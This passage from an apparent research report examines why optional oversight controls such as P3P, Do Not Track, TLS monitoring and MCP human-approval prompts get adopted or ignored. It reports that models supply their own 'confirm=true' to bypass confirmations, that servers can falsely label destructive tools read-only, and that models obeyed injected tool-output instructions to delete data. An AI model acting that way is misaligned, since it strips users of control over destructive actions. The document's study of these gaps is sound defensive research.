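| Opt-in, 2018 proposal | Both sides | That others can read the connection |
| ETSI's variant | The server's owner | That others can read it, with a description of who |
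| ETSI's variant without the notice | The server's owner | Nothing about monitoring |

The IETF's refusal kept monitoring out of TLS 1.3 itself, but the version that ETSI published gave clients less control than the one the IETF had turned down. The notice, like a P3P policy, is also a claim the client cannot verify. ETSI acknowledges that clients have to trust the server and the certificate issuer for its accuracy.

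The IETF's formal complaint was mainly about the name. In July 2017 it had objected to an earlier ETSI project called mcTLS, and ETSI replied that it did not plan to use the name TLS except for the IETF's own standards (ETSI, 2017, *Reply LS to IETF Security area directors on middlebox*). On 5 December 2018, the IETF's security area directors (2018) wrote that the reused key made eTLS a "qualitatively different protocol" and that the name would confuse people about its security. ETSI renamed the protocol Enterprise Transport Security, but the IETF had no power to stop another body from publishing the design.

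In February 2019, the variant also received an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-9191* (2019) rates it as medium severity, at 5.9 out of 10, because it lacks forward secrecy in each connection. ETSI describes that omission as deliberate.

### Evidence of use

Nobody appears to have published a count of the servers that use ETSI's variant, and outsiders cannot scan a company's internal network to find them. In April 2019, a reviewer handling ETSI's request to register a web address for the protocol asked whether it was already in wide use (*Request for well-known URI*, 2019).

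The underlying technique has official support in the United States. A draft guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) gave companies a choice of two methods. The first used Diffie-Hellman keys with a limited lifetime, much as ETSI does. Housley co-wrote a later draft, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Wells and colleagues, 2025), and its acknowledgements include Fenter and an employee of JPMorgan Chase. NIST (2025) published the final guide in September 2025, nine years after Kennedy's letter.

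NIST and its partners showed that companies could monitor their internal traffic while using TLS 1.3. This supports the critics' view that the IETF did not need to change the standard, but it also shows that the banks' need was real and lasting, and that they spent years without an agreed method. Staying on TLS 1.2 is also becoming harder for them. *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) set that requirement for new IETF protocols in January 2026.

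### Telephone networks and Salt Typhoon

Telephone companies have much less choice. In the United States, a 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires them to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Standards bodies, including ETSI, supply common interfaces so that police do not need a different system for each company. Because the law creates demand for these interfaces, if a standards body refused to write them, the work would probably move elsewhere and the wiretaps would continue.

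In November 2024, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies. The campaign is known as Salt Typhoon. The hackers stole customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. A foreign government could use such information to learn whom the United States was investigating.

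The IETF had predicted this kind of misuse in 2000, when it warned that people would eventually exploit wiretapping tools in ways their designers did not intend. The case is imperfect evidence, though, because the agencies did not say in that announcement that the hackers entered through the interception systems or used them to start new wiretaps. Call records would have been valuable to spies even without those systems. Telephone companies can also reply that removing the interface was never an option because they cannot lawfully refuse a valid court order.

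The critics' preferred alternatives have similar weaknesses, because any method a bank uses to inspect its traffic will create an attractive target for attackers. In 2019, the US National Security Agency warned companies about devices that decrypt and re-encrypt traffic in transit, one of the methods that opponents of passive decryption had suggested to the banks. Schneier (2019), in *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection*, quotes the agency's concern that an attacker could abuse such a device's certificate authority to impersonate legitimate services.

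### Who else could use a control

The dispute raises the question of who holds the power that any oversight feature creates, and who else could obtain it. With passive decryption, that power is a key, which can be stolen from any monitoring device that has a copy. The thief can then read traffic without changing anything that the bank or its customers would notice.

Replacing the key frequently limits the damage only if the company destroys every copy of the old keys. But investigators may need to read traffic recorded months earlier, so the company has to keep either the old keys or a decrypted archive. Complying can therefore prolong the risk that frequent replacement is meant to reduce.

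Preuß Mattsson (2024) argued that companies that need visibility should get it at the endpoints, through authenticated access to as little data as possible. A thief who gained that access would get less than one who stole a key to whole connections, but this approach would not solve the banks' problem of a dishonest employee who controls the endpoint.

The security argument is stronger against some controls than others. An approval prompt gives a remote attacker little to steal, and the person using it can see it. An emergency stop is riskier because someone who obtains the operator's credentials could halt every job at once, but the operator would notice immediately. Secret access to other people's data is the hardest to protect because the people it affects are not supposed to know when someone uses it.

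## What decides whether an optional control is used

The historical cases differ in who bears the burden of a control, who benefits from it, and what happens to a company that ignores it.

| Case | Who pays | Who benefits | Can others see compliance? | Default | Who can refuse or punish | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | Websites | Visitors | Only that a policy exists | No policy | Internet Explorer, which checked only the form | Many false or empty policies |
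| Do Not Track (DNT) | Advertising companies and publishers | Users | Hardly | Off in most browsers | Nobody | Most recipients ignored it |
| Global Privacy Control (GPC) | Websites and advertising companies | Users | In part | Off in most browsers | Regulators in California and some other states | Some sites honour it |
| Certificate Transparency | Certificate authorities | Website owners and users | Yes, immediately | The authority logs the certificate | Browsers | Almost universal |
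| Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) | Operators of servers, clients and routers | Users of congested networks | By testing each path | Servers accept it, but few clients ask | Nobody | Wide server support, little use |
| robots.txt | Crawler operators | Website owners | In server logs, unless the crawler uses a false name | Crawling allowed | Sites that can block a crawler | Search engines complied for decades, AI crawlers less evenly |
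| Content Credentials | AI companies and platforms | Viewers | By posting a test file | Platforms drop the record | Nobody until recently | Platforms usually remove the record |
| Monitoring in TLS 1.3 | Clients, through weaker secrecy | Banks and their supervisors | Only under the opt-in version | No monitoring | Working group participants | The IETF did not adopt it |

No single column predicts whether a control is used. Anyone can detect a platform stripping Content Credentials, but platforms stripped them anyway. P3P failed despite having a gatekeeper, while search engines followed robots.txt with almost no threat of punishment.

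### A decision rule

These factors fit into a simple inequality. An implementer honours a control when

*b + pL + qG > c*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *b* | The implementer's own benefit from honouring the control, such as goodwill |
| *p* | The added chance of a penalty if it ignores the control |
| *L* | The size of that penalty |
| *q* | The added chance of losing access to users or customers if it ignores the control |
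| *G* | What that access is worth |
| *c* | The cost of honouring the control, including lost revenue |

All amounts cover the same period, here one year. The word "added" matters in the definitions of *p* and *q*. For example, access to Internet Explorer's users was worth a lot to advertising networks, so *G* was large. But a site with a false policy kept its cookies about as reliably as one with an accurate policy, so *q* was close to zero.

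Suppose a news site earns $10 million a year from advertising and 20% of its visitors send an opt-out signal. Both figures are invented. If honouring the signal cuts revenue from those visitors by 4%, the lower of the two estimates from the DNT dispute, the site loses $80,000 a year. Keeping its consent software working costs an assumed $20,000 more, so *c* is $100,000. Suppose also that goodwill is worth $20,000. No browser blocks sites that ignore the signal, so *q* is zero. This example uses $1.35 million for *L*, the median of the nine California penalties, although those also covered other failings.

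| Situation | *b* | *pL* | Total | *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal duty | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $100,000 | The site ignores the signal |
| 1% yearly chance of a penalty | $20,000 | $13,500 | $33,500 | $100,000 | The site ignores the signal |
| 10% yearly chance of a penalty | $20,000 | $135,000 | $155,000 | $100,000 | The site honours the signal |

Honoring opt-outs makes financial sense for the site once the yearly chance of a penalty exceeds about 6%. If opted-out visitors brought in 52% less revenue, the higher estimate, that chance would have to exceed 77%.

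The real chance of a penalty is probably far below either figure. Six of the nine California penalties came in 2026. If only 1,000 similar businesses had been ignoring the signal that year, each would have faced a 0.6% chance of a penalty, or an expected fine of about $8,000 a year. At that level of risk, fines alone should persuade hardly any companies to comply, yet GPC has had more effect than DNT did. Companies may overestimate the risk, or they may count lawyers' fees and years of compulsory audits as part of the penalty. Some probably obey the law because it is the law. The inequality can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

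An order like Filson's covers all visitors, not just those who opted out, so for the news site it would put five times as much advertising revenue at risk as honouring the signal would have cost.

### When both sides have to act

The rule assumes each implementer decides alone, but a label is worthless if nobody reads it. Suppose a label brings its author 10 units of benefit if every recipient reads it, and writing it takes 2 units of effort. If a share *r* of recipients read it, the author's net gain is 10*r* − 2, which is positive only when *r* is above 20%.

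Recipients make the same calculation about authors. If software that reads labels costs a recipient 3 to build and would be worth 10 if every author supplied labels, recipients need more than 30% of authors to supply them. If 10% of authors write labels and 10% of recipients read them, both groups lose money and give up. At 40% of each, both gain and others join. With 40% of authors but only 10% of recipients, authors have a reason to stop supplying labels and recipients have a reason to start reading them, so the result depends on which group changes faster.

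The system is therefore stable both when nobody uses labels and when everybody does. An author who starts using them alone loses 2 and gains nothing, while one who stops when everybody else uses them avoids the loss of 2 but gives up 10. Universal use is better for both groups, but neither can bring it about alone. Developers of MCP servers face this choice over tool annotations, which are worth writing only if enough hosts act on them.

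Ozment and Schechter (2006) describe the general problem in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. A user adopts a technology when its benefit, given who has already adopted it, exceeds its cost. The technology can spread without help only if users could adopt it in some order where each one gains at the moment of joining. Often no such order exists because the first users would lose by adopting.

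The 20% tipping point is not very reliable. It assumes that every additional reader adds the same value, whereas Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve on which early adopters add the most. The benefit on that curve is ln(1 + *Qx*), where *x* is the share of adopters, *Q* is e^*M* − 1 and *M* is the benefit when everyone has adopted. If *M* is 10 and the cost is 2, the tipping point falls to 0.03%. If the same benefit and cost are measured in units ten times larger, as 1 and 0.2, it becomes 13%. A real threshold cannot depend on the choice of units, so the model can show that a threshold exists but not where it is.

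### Defaults and mandates

A default can move one side past its adoption threshold without each user having to decide, as it did for web servers that accept ECN. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017, RFC 8170) explains why the makers of server software were willing to change the default. Early ECN traffic had made some home routers crash, so firewalls began stripping the ECN fields or dropping the packets. But a server that accepted ECN only when a client requested it ran almost no risk.

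Most clients did not follow servers in enabling Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), and server support was of little use to them unless congested routers also marked packets. Internet Explorer 10's default similarly led more browsers to send Do Not Track (DNT) signals but did not get websites to honor them.

A mandate on one group can start wider adoption if the group is large enough. Credit card companies required online merchants to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, and merchants complied. But Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates for such sites, when .com alone had 40 million registered names. The merchants' customers needed encryption for payments, but that did little for owners of sites that sold nothing.

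*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) attributes the later spread of HTTPS to three changes. Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and easier to obtain, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. In terms of the rule, the first change lowered *c* and the second raised *q*. The changes overlapped, so we cannot tell from this history how much each contributed. Chrome probably could not have warned users about most of the web while certificates were still expensive and difficult to install.

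### Why a missing label means so little

Controls that prove where something came from are also less useful when recipients don't know who uses them. Ozment and Schechter use the example of Bob, who receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. Bob should reject it as a forgery if Alice signs all her email, but accept it if she has never used signatures. Unless he knows which is true, he has to either accept unsigned messages and lose most of the benefit of signatures, or reject them and lose contact with everyone who does not sign.

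Content Credentials are stuck at this point, while Chrome's deadline for Certificate Transparency gave a missing proof a meaning.

Ozment and Schechter suggested a more general solution. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the domain name system, would let a domain publish a signed statement that it always authenticates its messages. Recipients could then safely reject unsigned messages from that domain while still accepting them from others. But DNSSEC was itself hard to get adopted, because the companies that run registries such as .com would pay for more memory and bandwidth while most of the benefit went to others. Bucknall and colleagues report that DNSSEC adoption is still below 10%, more than 20 years after it was introduced.

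The remote-login program SSH was easier to adopt at first. It also had to distinguish secure servers from insecure ones, which it did by remembering each server from the first connection. Most people used it to reach computers in their own organisation, so one administrator could introduce it and get nearly all the benefit without waiting for anyone outside. An approval or logging feature that is useful within one company could spread in the same way.

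### How the rule compares with research on protocol adoption

Most of the inequality restates older advice. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, published by the Internet Architecture Board as RFC 5218, Thaler and Aboba (2008) concluded from case studies that it is most important for a new protocol to meet a real need and to benefit early adopters before everyone else has joined. Adoption is easiest when the organisations that do the work also get the benefit. Thaler's later document sets a stricter condition, that the benefits should exceed the costs for each party, and counts regulation as a way to impose a cost on those who refuse.

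Most oversight features are meant to protect a user or an authority from the party that has to implement them, so that party has little reason to want them. A faster protocol can succeed because its implementers want it, but advertising companies would probably want an opt-out signal only if it did not restrict them much.

Multicast, as Thaler and Aboba describe it, closely parallels Do Not Track. It lets a sender transmit one copy of a video stream, which routers duplicate for many viewers. Some network operators charged customers for bandwidth, and multicast would have let those customers buy less. Multicast also required support from every router between the sender and a viewer. The industry largely chose to send many separate copies instead.

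The two documents give less guidance on whether good design can make up for weak incentives. Thaler and Aboba found that technical quality had little effect on initial success. They also argue that when a protocol lacks implementations and users, the cause is that somebody in the chain has nothing to gain. They consider the "chicken-and-egg" problem, a common explanation for such failures, to be a symptom. The two-sided example partly contradicts this, because authors and recipients would both gain if everyone used labels, yet use can remain at zero. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017), a study of email security, likewise says that network protocols often need a minimum level of deployment before their benefits exceed their costs.

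Mandates do not always work. Thaler's main example is IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, while Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it. Thaler found that few of these measures were valuable enough to drive much deployment. This fits the inequality if *pL* was too small, but nobody appears to have estimated *pL* beforehand.

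Coordinated action by competitors did more for IPv6. An internet company that switched alone risked losing customers whose equipment failed, so on World IPv6 Day many large companies switched together. This suggests that *c* depends on what rivals do. The four AI companies that backed a common training opt-out in October 2026 may benefit in the same way, because none would be giving up pages that the other three could still use, although developers outside the group could still use them.

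Large-sample evidence on adoption is limited. *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015) applied data mining to IETF specifications and found that security extensions were the most likely to fail among new application and transport protocols, and that backward compatibility was important for extensions. The paper describes the work as preliminary. A security extension is not quite the same as an oversight feature, but both tend to burden one party to protect another.

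An inequality also treats adoption as a private decision, when other parties may be trying to prevent it. Anderson and Baqer argue in *Reconciling Multiple Objectives* that security protocols determine who can do what with whom, so their adoption is political as well as economic. The inequality can describe an advertising company's reason to ignore DNT, but it explains little about the years that company's representatives spent disputing the definition of tracking, which affected whether there would be anything to honour.

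### What the rule does not explain

Decades of compliance with robots.txt are the evidence hardest to reconcile with the rule. It explains fairly well why search engines complied, since they lost little by doing so. It explains less convincingly why AI companies that collect training data would comply, yet *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites research in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta followed the instructions, as did the crawler of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

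These companies may fear lawsuits or expect websites to block them. Their engineers may also regard ignoring robots.txt as bad conduct, as crawler developers did for a long time before ignoring it became profitable. These motives could go into *b*, *p* or *q*. But if an analyst can raise *b* after seeing that a company complied, the rule will fit every possible result and predict nothing. The analyst therefore has to estimate the terms before looking at the outcome.

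The rule also assumes that somebody decides whether to use the control, but in ossification nobody does. Even if a standards body changes every incentive in the inequality, old equipment can still make the control unusable.

A signal also doesn't always reflect the sender's choice. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that content management systems or search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files. A recipient that wants an excuse to ignore a signal can point to such defaults, as advertisers did with Internet Explorer 10. Better evidence of what users want could therefore raise compliance, even if the terms in the rule changed little.

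### The problem with famous cases

Eight cases are too few to distinguish between six explanations. Certificate Transparency cost little and had strong enforcement, while DNT was expensive for advertisers and had none, so either factor could explain the difference in outcome. GPC is the only case here that combines a substantial loss of revenue with real penalties, and its result is mixed. There is no example of a control that is expensive for implementers, immediately verifiable by outsiders and enforced by a gatekeeper, although that combination would best test how far implementers can go in refusing a control.

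The cases are also not a random sample. P3P and DNT left a large public record because people fought over them, and a control that worked without dispute, or that nobody built, would attract fewer studies. Thaler and Aboba had a related problem. They said they included only enough case studies to be "sufficient to justify the conclusions". Choosing cases this way is reasonable for illustrating an argument, but it doesn't test the argument.

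In a study published by the RFC Editor, Huitema (2021) estimated how widely each of 20 randomly chosen RFCs from 2018 was used, which gives a rough base rate for adoption.

| Deployment | Number of documents |
|---|---|
| High | 3 |
| Medium | 6 |
| Some | 3 |
| One implementation | 3 |
| Unknown | 4 |
| Not applicable | 1 |

Only three of the documents, including TLS 1.3, reached high deployment. The sample is small, and many of them were informational and did not define protocols. But limited use is evidently common for specifications of all kinds, so an unused oversight feature does not by itself show that companies resisted oversight. Comparing it with other optional features of similar age and complexity in the same standard would be more informative.

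The choice of sample can change a measurement, and a study of well-known sites can overstate how common an opt-out is. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites an audit of websites in AI training collections that found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, almost eight times the 3.4% found in a random sample of domains from the same collections.

### Conditions to test

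The historical cases support the following predictions, but they cannot also serve as an independent test of them.

| Condition | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Honouring the control costs recipients money, and nobody can punish or refuse them | Most recipients ignore it | Most of them honour it for several years |
| A gatekeeper refuses anything that fails a test of actual conduct, and passing is cheap | Almost all implementers comply soon after refusals begin | Many accept the loss of access |
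| The gatekeeper tests only the form of a declaration | Declarations become common but remain unreliable | A random audit finds that most are accurate |
| A default changes on one side only | That side moves, and the other moves only if it now gains | The other side follows at a loss |
| The control is cheap and helps the implementer's own business | It spreads without enforcement | Few implementers include it, even after it is well known |
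| The control crosses intermediaries that rarely see it | It often fails to arrive, even if both ends support it | It arrives as reliably as features in daily use |

Agent protocols provide new cases, but they may be too recent to judge. Thaler and Aboba advise waiting 5–10 years before calling an average protocol a failure, and Anthropic released MCP only in November 2024. However, MCP has spread quickly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers about 15 months after its release, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach that many machines. Low use of a feature introduced a few months ago proves little, but low use of a feature that has been available for most of MCP's rapid growth is stronger evidence than the feature's age suggests.

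## Human approval in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an AI model use tools that other people wrote to delete files, send messages or move money. Under the MCP specification, there SHOULD always be a "human in the loop with the ability to deny tool ...". Two programs can request that person's approval: the host, which runs the model, and the server, which provides the tool. In 2026, researchers paired destructive tools with popular open-source applications and found that in most pairs neither program requested approval by default.

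The rule's wording has not changed since the first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024). Hosts also SHOULD show users which tools the model can reach, indicate when it calls one, and present confirmation prompts. But SHOULD lets a host's maker omit the prompt without disclosing its reason, and MCP "does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

### The host's prompt and the server's question

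A host can ask the user to approve a tool call before forwarding it to the server. It might show the tool's name and inputs and wait for the user to click "allow" or "deny". The server plays no part in this and never receives a call that the user denies.

A server can ask through elicitation, an MCP request that puts a question to the user through the host. Following Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a server that manages customer records could use it like this:

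1. The host sends a call to delete 40 records, with metadata declaring that it can show questions to the user.
2. The server replies that it needs more input and includes a question, such as "Delete 40 customer records?"
3. The host shows the question and makes clear which server is asking.
4. The user accepts, declines or closes the window.
5. The host repeats the call with the answer attached, and the server deletes the records only if the user accepted.

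MCP's designers intended elicitation mainly for collecting information, such as a missing username, but a server can also use it to request approval with a yes-or-no question. Hosts do not have to support elicitation. A server MUST NOT send a question in a form the host has not declared support for, and it MUST handle cases where the host fails to process a question. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Neither Side Confirms* that the specification does not settle whether a server should fail open (proceed without approval) or fail closed (refuse) when it receives a dangerous call and the host cannot ask the user.

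The server also lacks the information it needs to choose well. It can check whether the host lets it ask the user, but not whether the host has already asked. An "accept" proves only that the host sent it, because the server cannot tell who clicked or whether anyone did.

### Tool annotations and the problem of trust

Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four optional annotations to each tool. These can help a host decide when to ask for human approval. The definitions below come from the Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for developers. The last column is based on *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

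| Annotation | What it describes | What a host should assume if it is missing | How a host might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | It can make changes | Skip the prompt for a read-only tool |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, not just add to it | It can destroy | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call has no further effect | Repeating it may have further effects | Retry safely after a failure |
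| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with unpredictable outside sources, such as the web | It does | Check its output for untrusted content |

These defaults are the reverse of P3P's, under which a site was taken to deny any practice it left out. A tool with no annotations counts as potentially destructive, even if it only reports the weather. A server therefore gains no advantage by omitting annotations if hosts apply the defaults.

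A server can still falsely mark a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. To prevent this, clients MUST distrust annotations from untrusted servers, but according to the blog post, most clients trust any server the user has installed. Nearly every connected server therefore counts as trusted, and the rule has little effect.

MCP's designers argued about this before they adopted annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and leaving each client to decide how much weight to give it.

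Spahr-Summers's objection is convincing for labels that remove a safeguard. A dishonest server gains by labeling a destructive tool read-only, because the host may then skip the approval prompt. It gains nothing by labeling a tool destructive, so a host can safely act on that warning from any server. Annotations also help when the server is honest but the model makes a mistake, such as misreading a request and choosing the wrong tool. A host that knows which tools are destructive can then stop the call.

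Even accurate labels describe only one tool at a time. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone, but not when the same agent also reads web pages that could contain an attacker's instructions and has a tool that can send data out. Several proposals would add annotations for such risks, including one by GitHub and OpenAI. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, asked how the new labels in an early draft of one proposal would change a client's behavior. This is a good test because existing labels are barely used. The blog post reported that no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts.

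A discussion group that includes Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Anthropic is reviewing the proposals. Under its Model Context Protocol charter, the group can only make recommendations, but these companies build both hosts and servers, so they could start using a label on both sides at once.

### How many tools have annotations

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 in MCP's official registry to measure how common annotations are. All 7,258 run on the user's own computer and come from npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. Afsar tried to start each sampled server once, without supplying credentials or repairing anything. Of the 400, 195 started and completed MCP's opening exchange, 150 failed, 53 needed credentials and 2 were no longer available.

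The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools. Every tool must have a schema, which describes the inputs it accepts, and Afsar found no fatal errors in any of the schemas. But 58.8% of the tools had no annotations. A developer is likely to notice a broken schema quickly because hosts may be unable to use the tool, whereas a missing annotation causes no error. The schema result looks slightly better than it should because Afsar could not check servers that were too broken to start.

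Among the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Developers who left out the labels therefore seem to have decided once for the whole server, or never considered the question, rather than judging each tool separately. Old software is an unlikely cause, because 192 of the 195 servers supported the June 2025 version of MCP, which came out after annotations were introduced.

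The sample excludes servers that companies host remotely, which had become the largest group in the registry by August 2026. Local npm servers made up only about 31% of the registry. Remote servers may have more annotations if professional teams maintain them, but Afsar did not test this. Afsar also did not check whether the annotations in the sample were accurate. The study does show that measuring only well-known servers can mislead. In an earlier set of 24 hand-picked ones, 41.5% of tools lacked annotations.

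### Which controls applications include

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined the host's side in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software that uses MCP and excluded projects with fewer than 10 stars, GitHub's version of a "like". They used one AI model to identify 1,723 applications among the remaining 6,990 projects, and another to search each application's code for three kinds of control.

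| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs of at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| A way to switch servers or tools on and off in advance | 77.2% |
| A step that holds a call until the user approves or refuses it | 37.2% |

The most common combination, in 40% of the applications, was logging and an on/off list but no approval step. Another 20% had neither a list nor an approval step. For example, NextChat logged each call and ran it immediately, while ChatMCP opened a window that the user had to answer before the call ran.

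This ranking fits the prediction that a control will spread without enforcement if it imposes little burden and helps the implementer's business. Logs help developers find faults without interrupting anyone. Approval prompts slow the product down, and their main benefit is preventing rare accidents that users may never learn they avoided.

The logging figure overstates oversight because it includes applications that record only the connection to a server, and a log can't stop a call. The approval figure may make the lack of approval prompts look slightly worse than it is, because about 31% of the applications were developer tools or infrastructure rather than assistants, and a prompt may make less sense in those. The AI classifications matched human labels 98.3% of the time in the 50 applications labelled by hand. But they are based on the code of open-source projects, so they don't show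 which settings people use.

### Destructive tools and the hosts that call them

Whether a person sees a dangerous call depends on the server and host together, and Yao and colleagues measured both. They used a program to search 1,000 registry projects, including the 200 most popular, for tools that might delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two AI models from different companies then read the code of 366 of these tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The models classified 269 as destructive.

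| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive but does not ask | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can give itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but proceeds if the host cannot show the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore had no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between the first two rows is much less certain. The search program missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 projects that the researchers checked in full, so their estimate depends heavily on that check. Two people who independently labelled 60 tools agreed with the AI models about the type of confirmation for 58 of them. They also found that the models had counted some reversible actions, such as renaming a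 project, as destructive.

The tools in the third row run only if the call includes something like `confirm=true`. This looks like approval, but the model writes the call, so no person is involved. In 135 of 160 test runs, one model included the confirmation in its first attempt at a deletion the user had asked for, before the server had requested confirmation.

Only 36 of the 1,000 projects mentioned elicitation. In 19 of them, a total of 168 tools used it by default before a destructive action. If the host could not show the question, 100 of these tools accepted a confirmation from the model instead, 30 proceeded without confirmation and 38 refused.

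Yao and colleagues traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 41 popular open-source hosts with their default settings. Of these hosts, 25 were applications and 16 were software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents.

| What the host does by default | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts before ordinary calls | 7 | 0 |
| Uses annotations to decide whether to prompt | 1 | 0 |
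| Lets an AI classifier decide | 1 | 0 |
| Has no approval step | 16 | 16 |

AI coding agents did the tracing, and a second agent repeated it for 20 hosts and got the same result each time. Eight of the 25 applications (32%) are in the first two rows. This is close to the 37.2% that Majeed and colleagues found in a much larger sample using a looser test.

Marking a tool as destructive had no effect in 39 of the 41 hosts, so server developers have little reason to add the label. This is another instance of the two-sided adoption problem. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, was the only host with a fixed rule that used the destructive label. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, did, however, skip its prompt for tools marked read-only.

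The researchers then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each application and weighted the tools to represent the registry. The call would run without any enforced approval in 60.7% of these pairs. The host prompted the user in 31.9%, and the server did so in only about 3%.

Including the SDKs raises the unapproved share to 74.9%, but this is a less fair measure because SDK makers deliberately leave approval to the programmers who use their kits. Of the 16 kits, 12 offer a way to add it. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, to the original 25 lowers the share to 47.5%, though the researchers had to rely on documentation for those seven. Every application counts equally, however many users it has, so these figures do not measure the share of real deletions that nobody approves.

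### A deletion that nobody approves

One server in the registry has a tool that deletes databases but first asks the user to confirm through elicitation, which is more care than most developers take. Suppose someone connects the server to Cline, an open-source coding assistant, and asks Cline to delete an old test database, but the model misreads the request and chooses the live customer database.

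1. The model asks to call the deletion tool with the name of the live database.
2. Cline does not prompt for MCP tools by default, so it forwards the call.
3. The server checks whether Cline can show its question to the user, and finds that Cline has not declared support for elicitation.
4. The server's code treats the missing support as a reason to proceed, and deletes the database.
5. Cline passes the result to the model, and the user finds out afterwards.

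The server's default makes sense if hosts ask before dangerous calls, and Cline's makes sense if servers protect their own dangerous tools. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default, on the stated assumption that "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server for Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, also proceeds by default when elicitation is unavailable.

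Failing closed would have saved the database, but it can also block calls that users have already approved in more careful hosts. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, prompts the user before ordinary calls but does not support elicitation. A user could approve the deletion in Gemini CLI, and the server would still refuse it because it cannot detect that approval. Users would probably blame the server, so its developer has a reason to let calls through.

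Attackers can exploit the same gap. In tests on four SDKs, four of five low-cost models followed instructions planted in a tool's output and deleted something the user had not asked them to delete. Across those four models, this happened in about half of the runs.

### Changing the defaults

Yao and colleagues calculated how three changes would affect the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that their search program flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out to be harmless.

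| Change | Pairs with no approval | Pairs in which the server refuses | Harmless flagged tools that trigger a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host supports elicitation | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a tool's annotations mark it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation would achieve little because so few servers use it. If every destructive tool refused to run without approval, there would be no unapproved calls, but most of the tools would be unusable in most applications. This calculation exempts tools that already ask for approval outside MCP, for example on their own web page.

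Prompting the user unless a tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive would help most, and it needs no change to MCP because hosts would only be applying the existing defaults. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that the server does not guard and that are wrongly labelled as safe. The true figure is probably higher, rising to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts once the estimate includes the destructive tools that the search program missed. Hosts could catch some of these by skipping the prompt only for tools labelled read-only, but they would then prompt users more often.

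This change would also give server developers a reason to write annotations, because users would complain about prompts for harmless tools. But it would reward false "read-only" labels too, much as Internet Explorer's cookie filter rewarded false P3P policies. The calculation assumes honest servers, so it doesn't estimate how many developers would mislabel a tool to avoid the prompts.

The rise from 32.5% to 82.6% is the most serious drawback. These figures are percentages of tool and application combinations, and the number of interruptions in a working day would depend on how often people use each tool. Still, users would face many more questions whose correct answer is yes, and they could learn to stop reading them.

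### Prompts that people approve without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported 93% in March 2026. These rates by themselves prove little about whether users review the prompts carefully, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful user would have approved them too.

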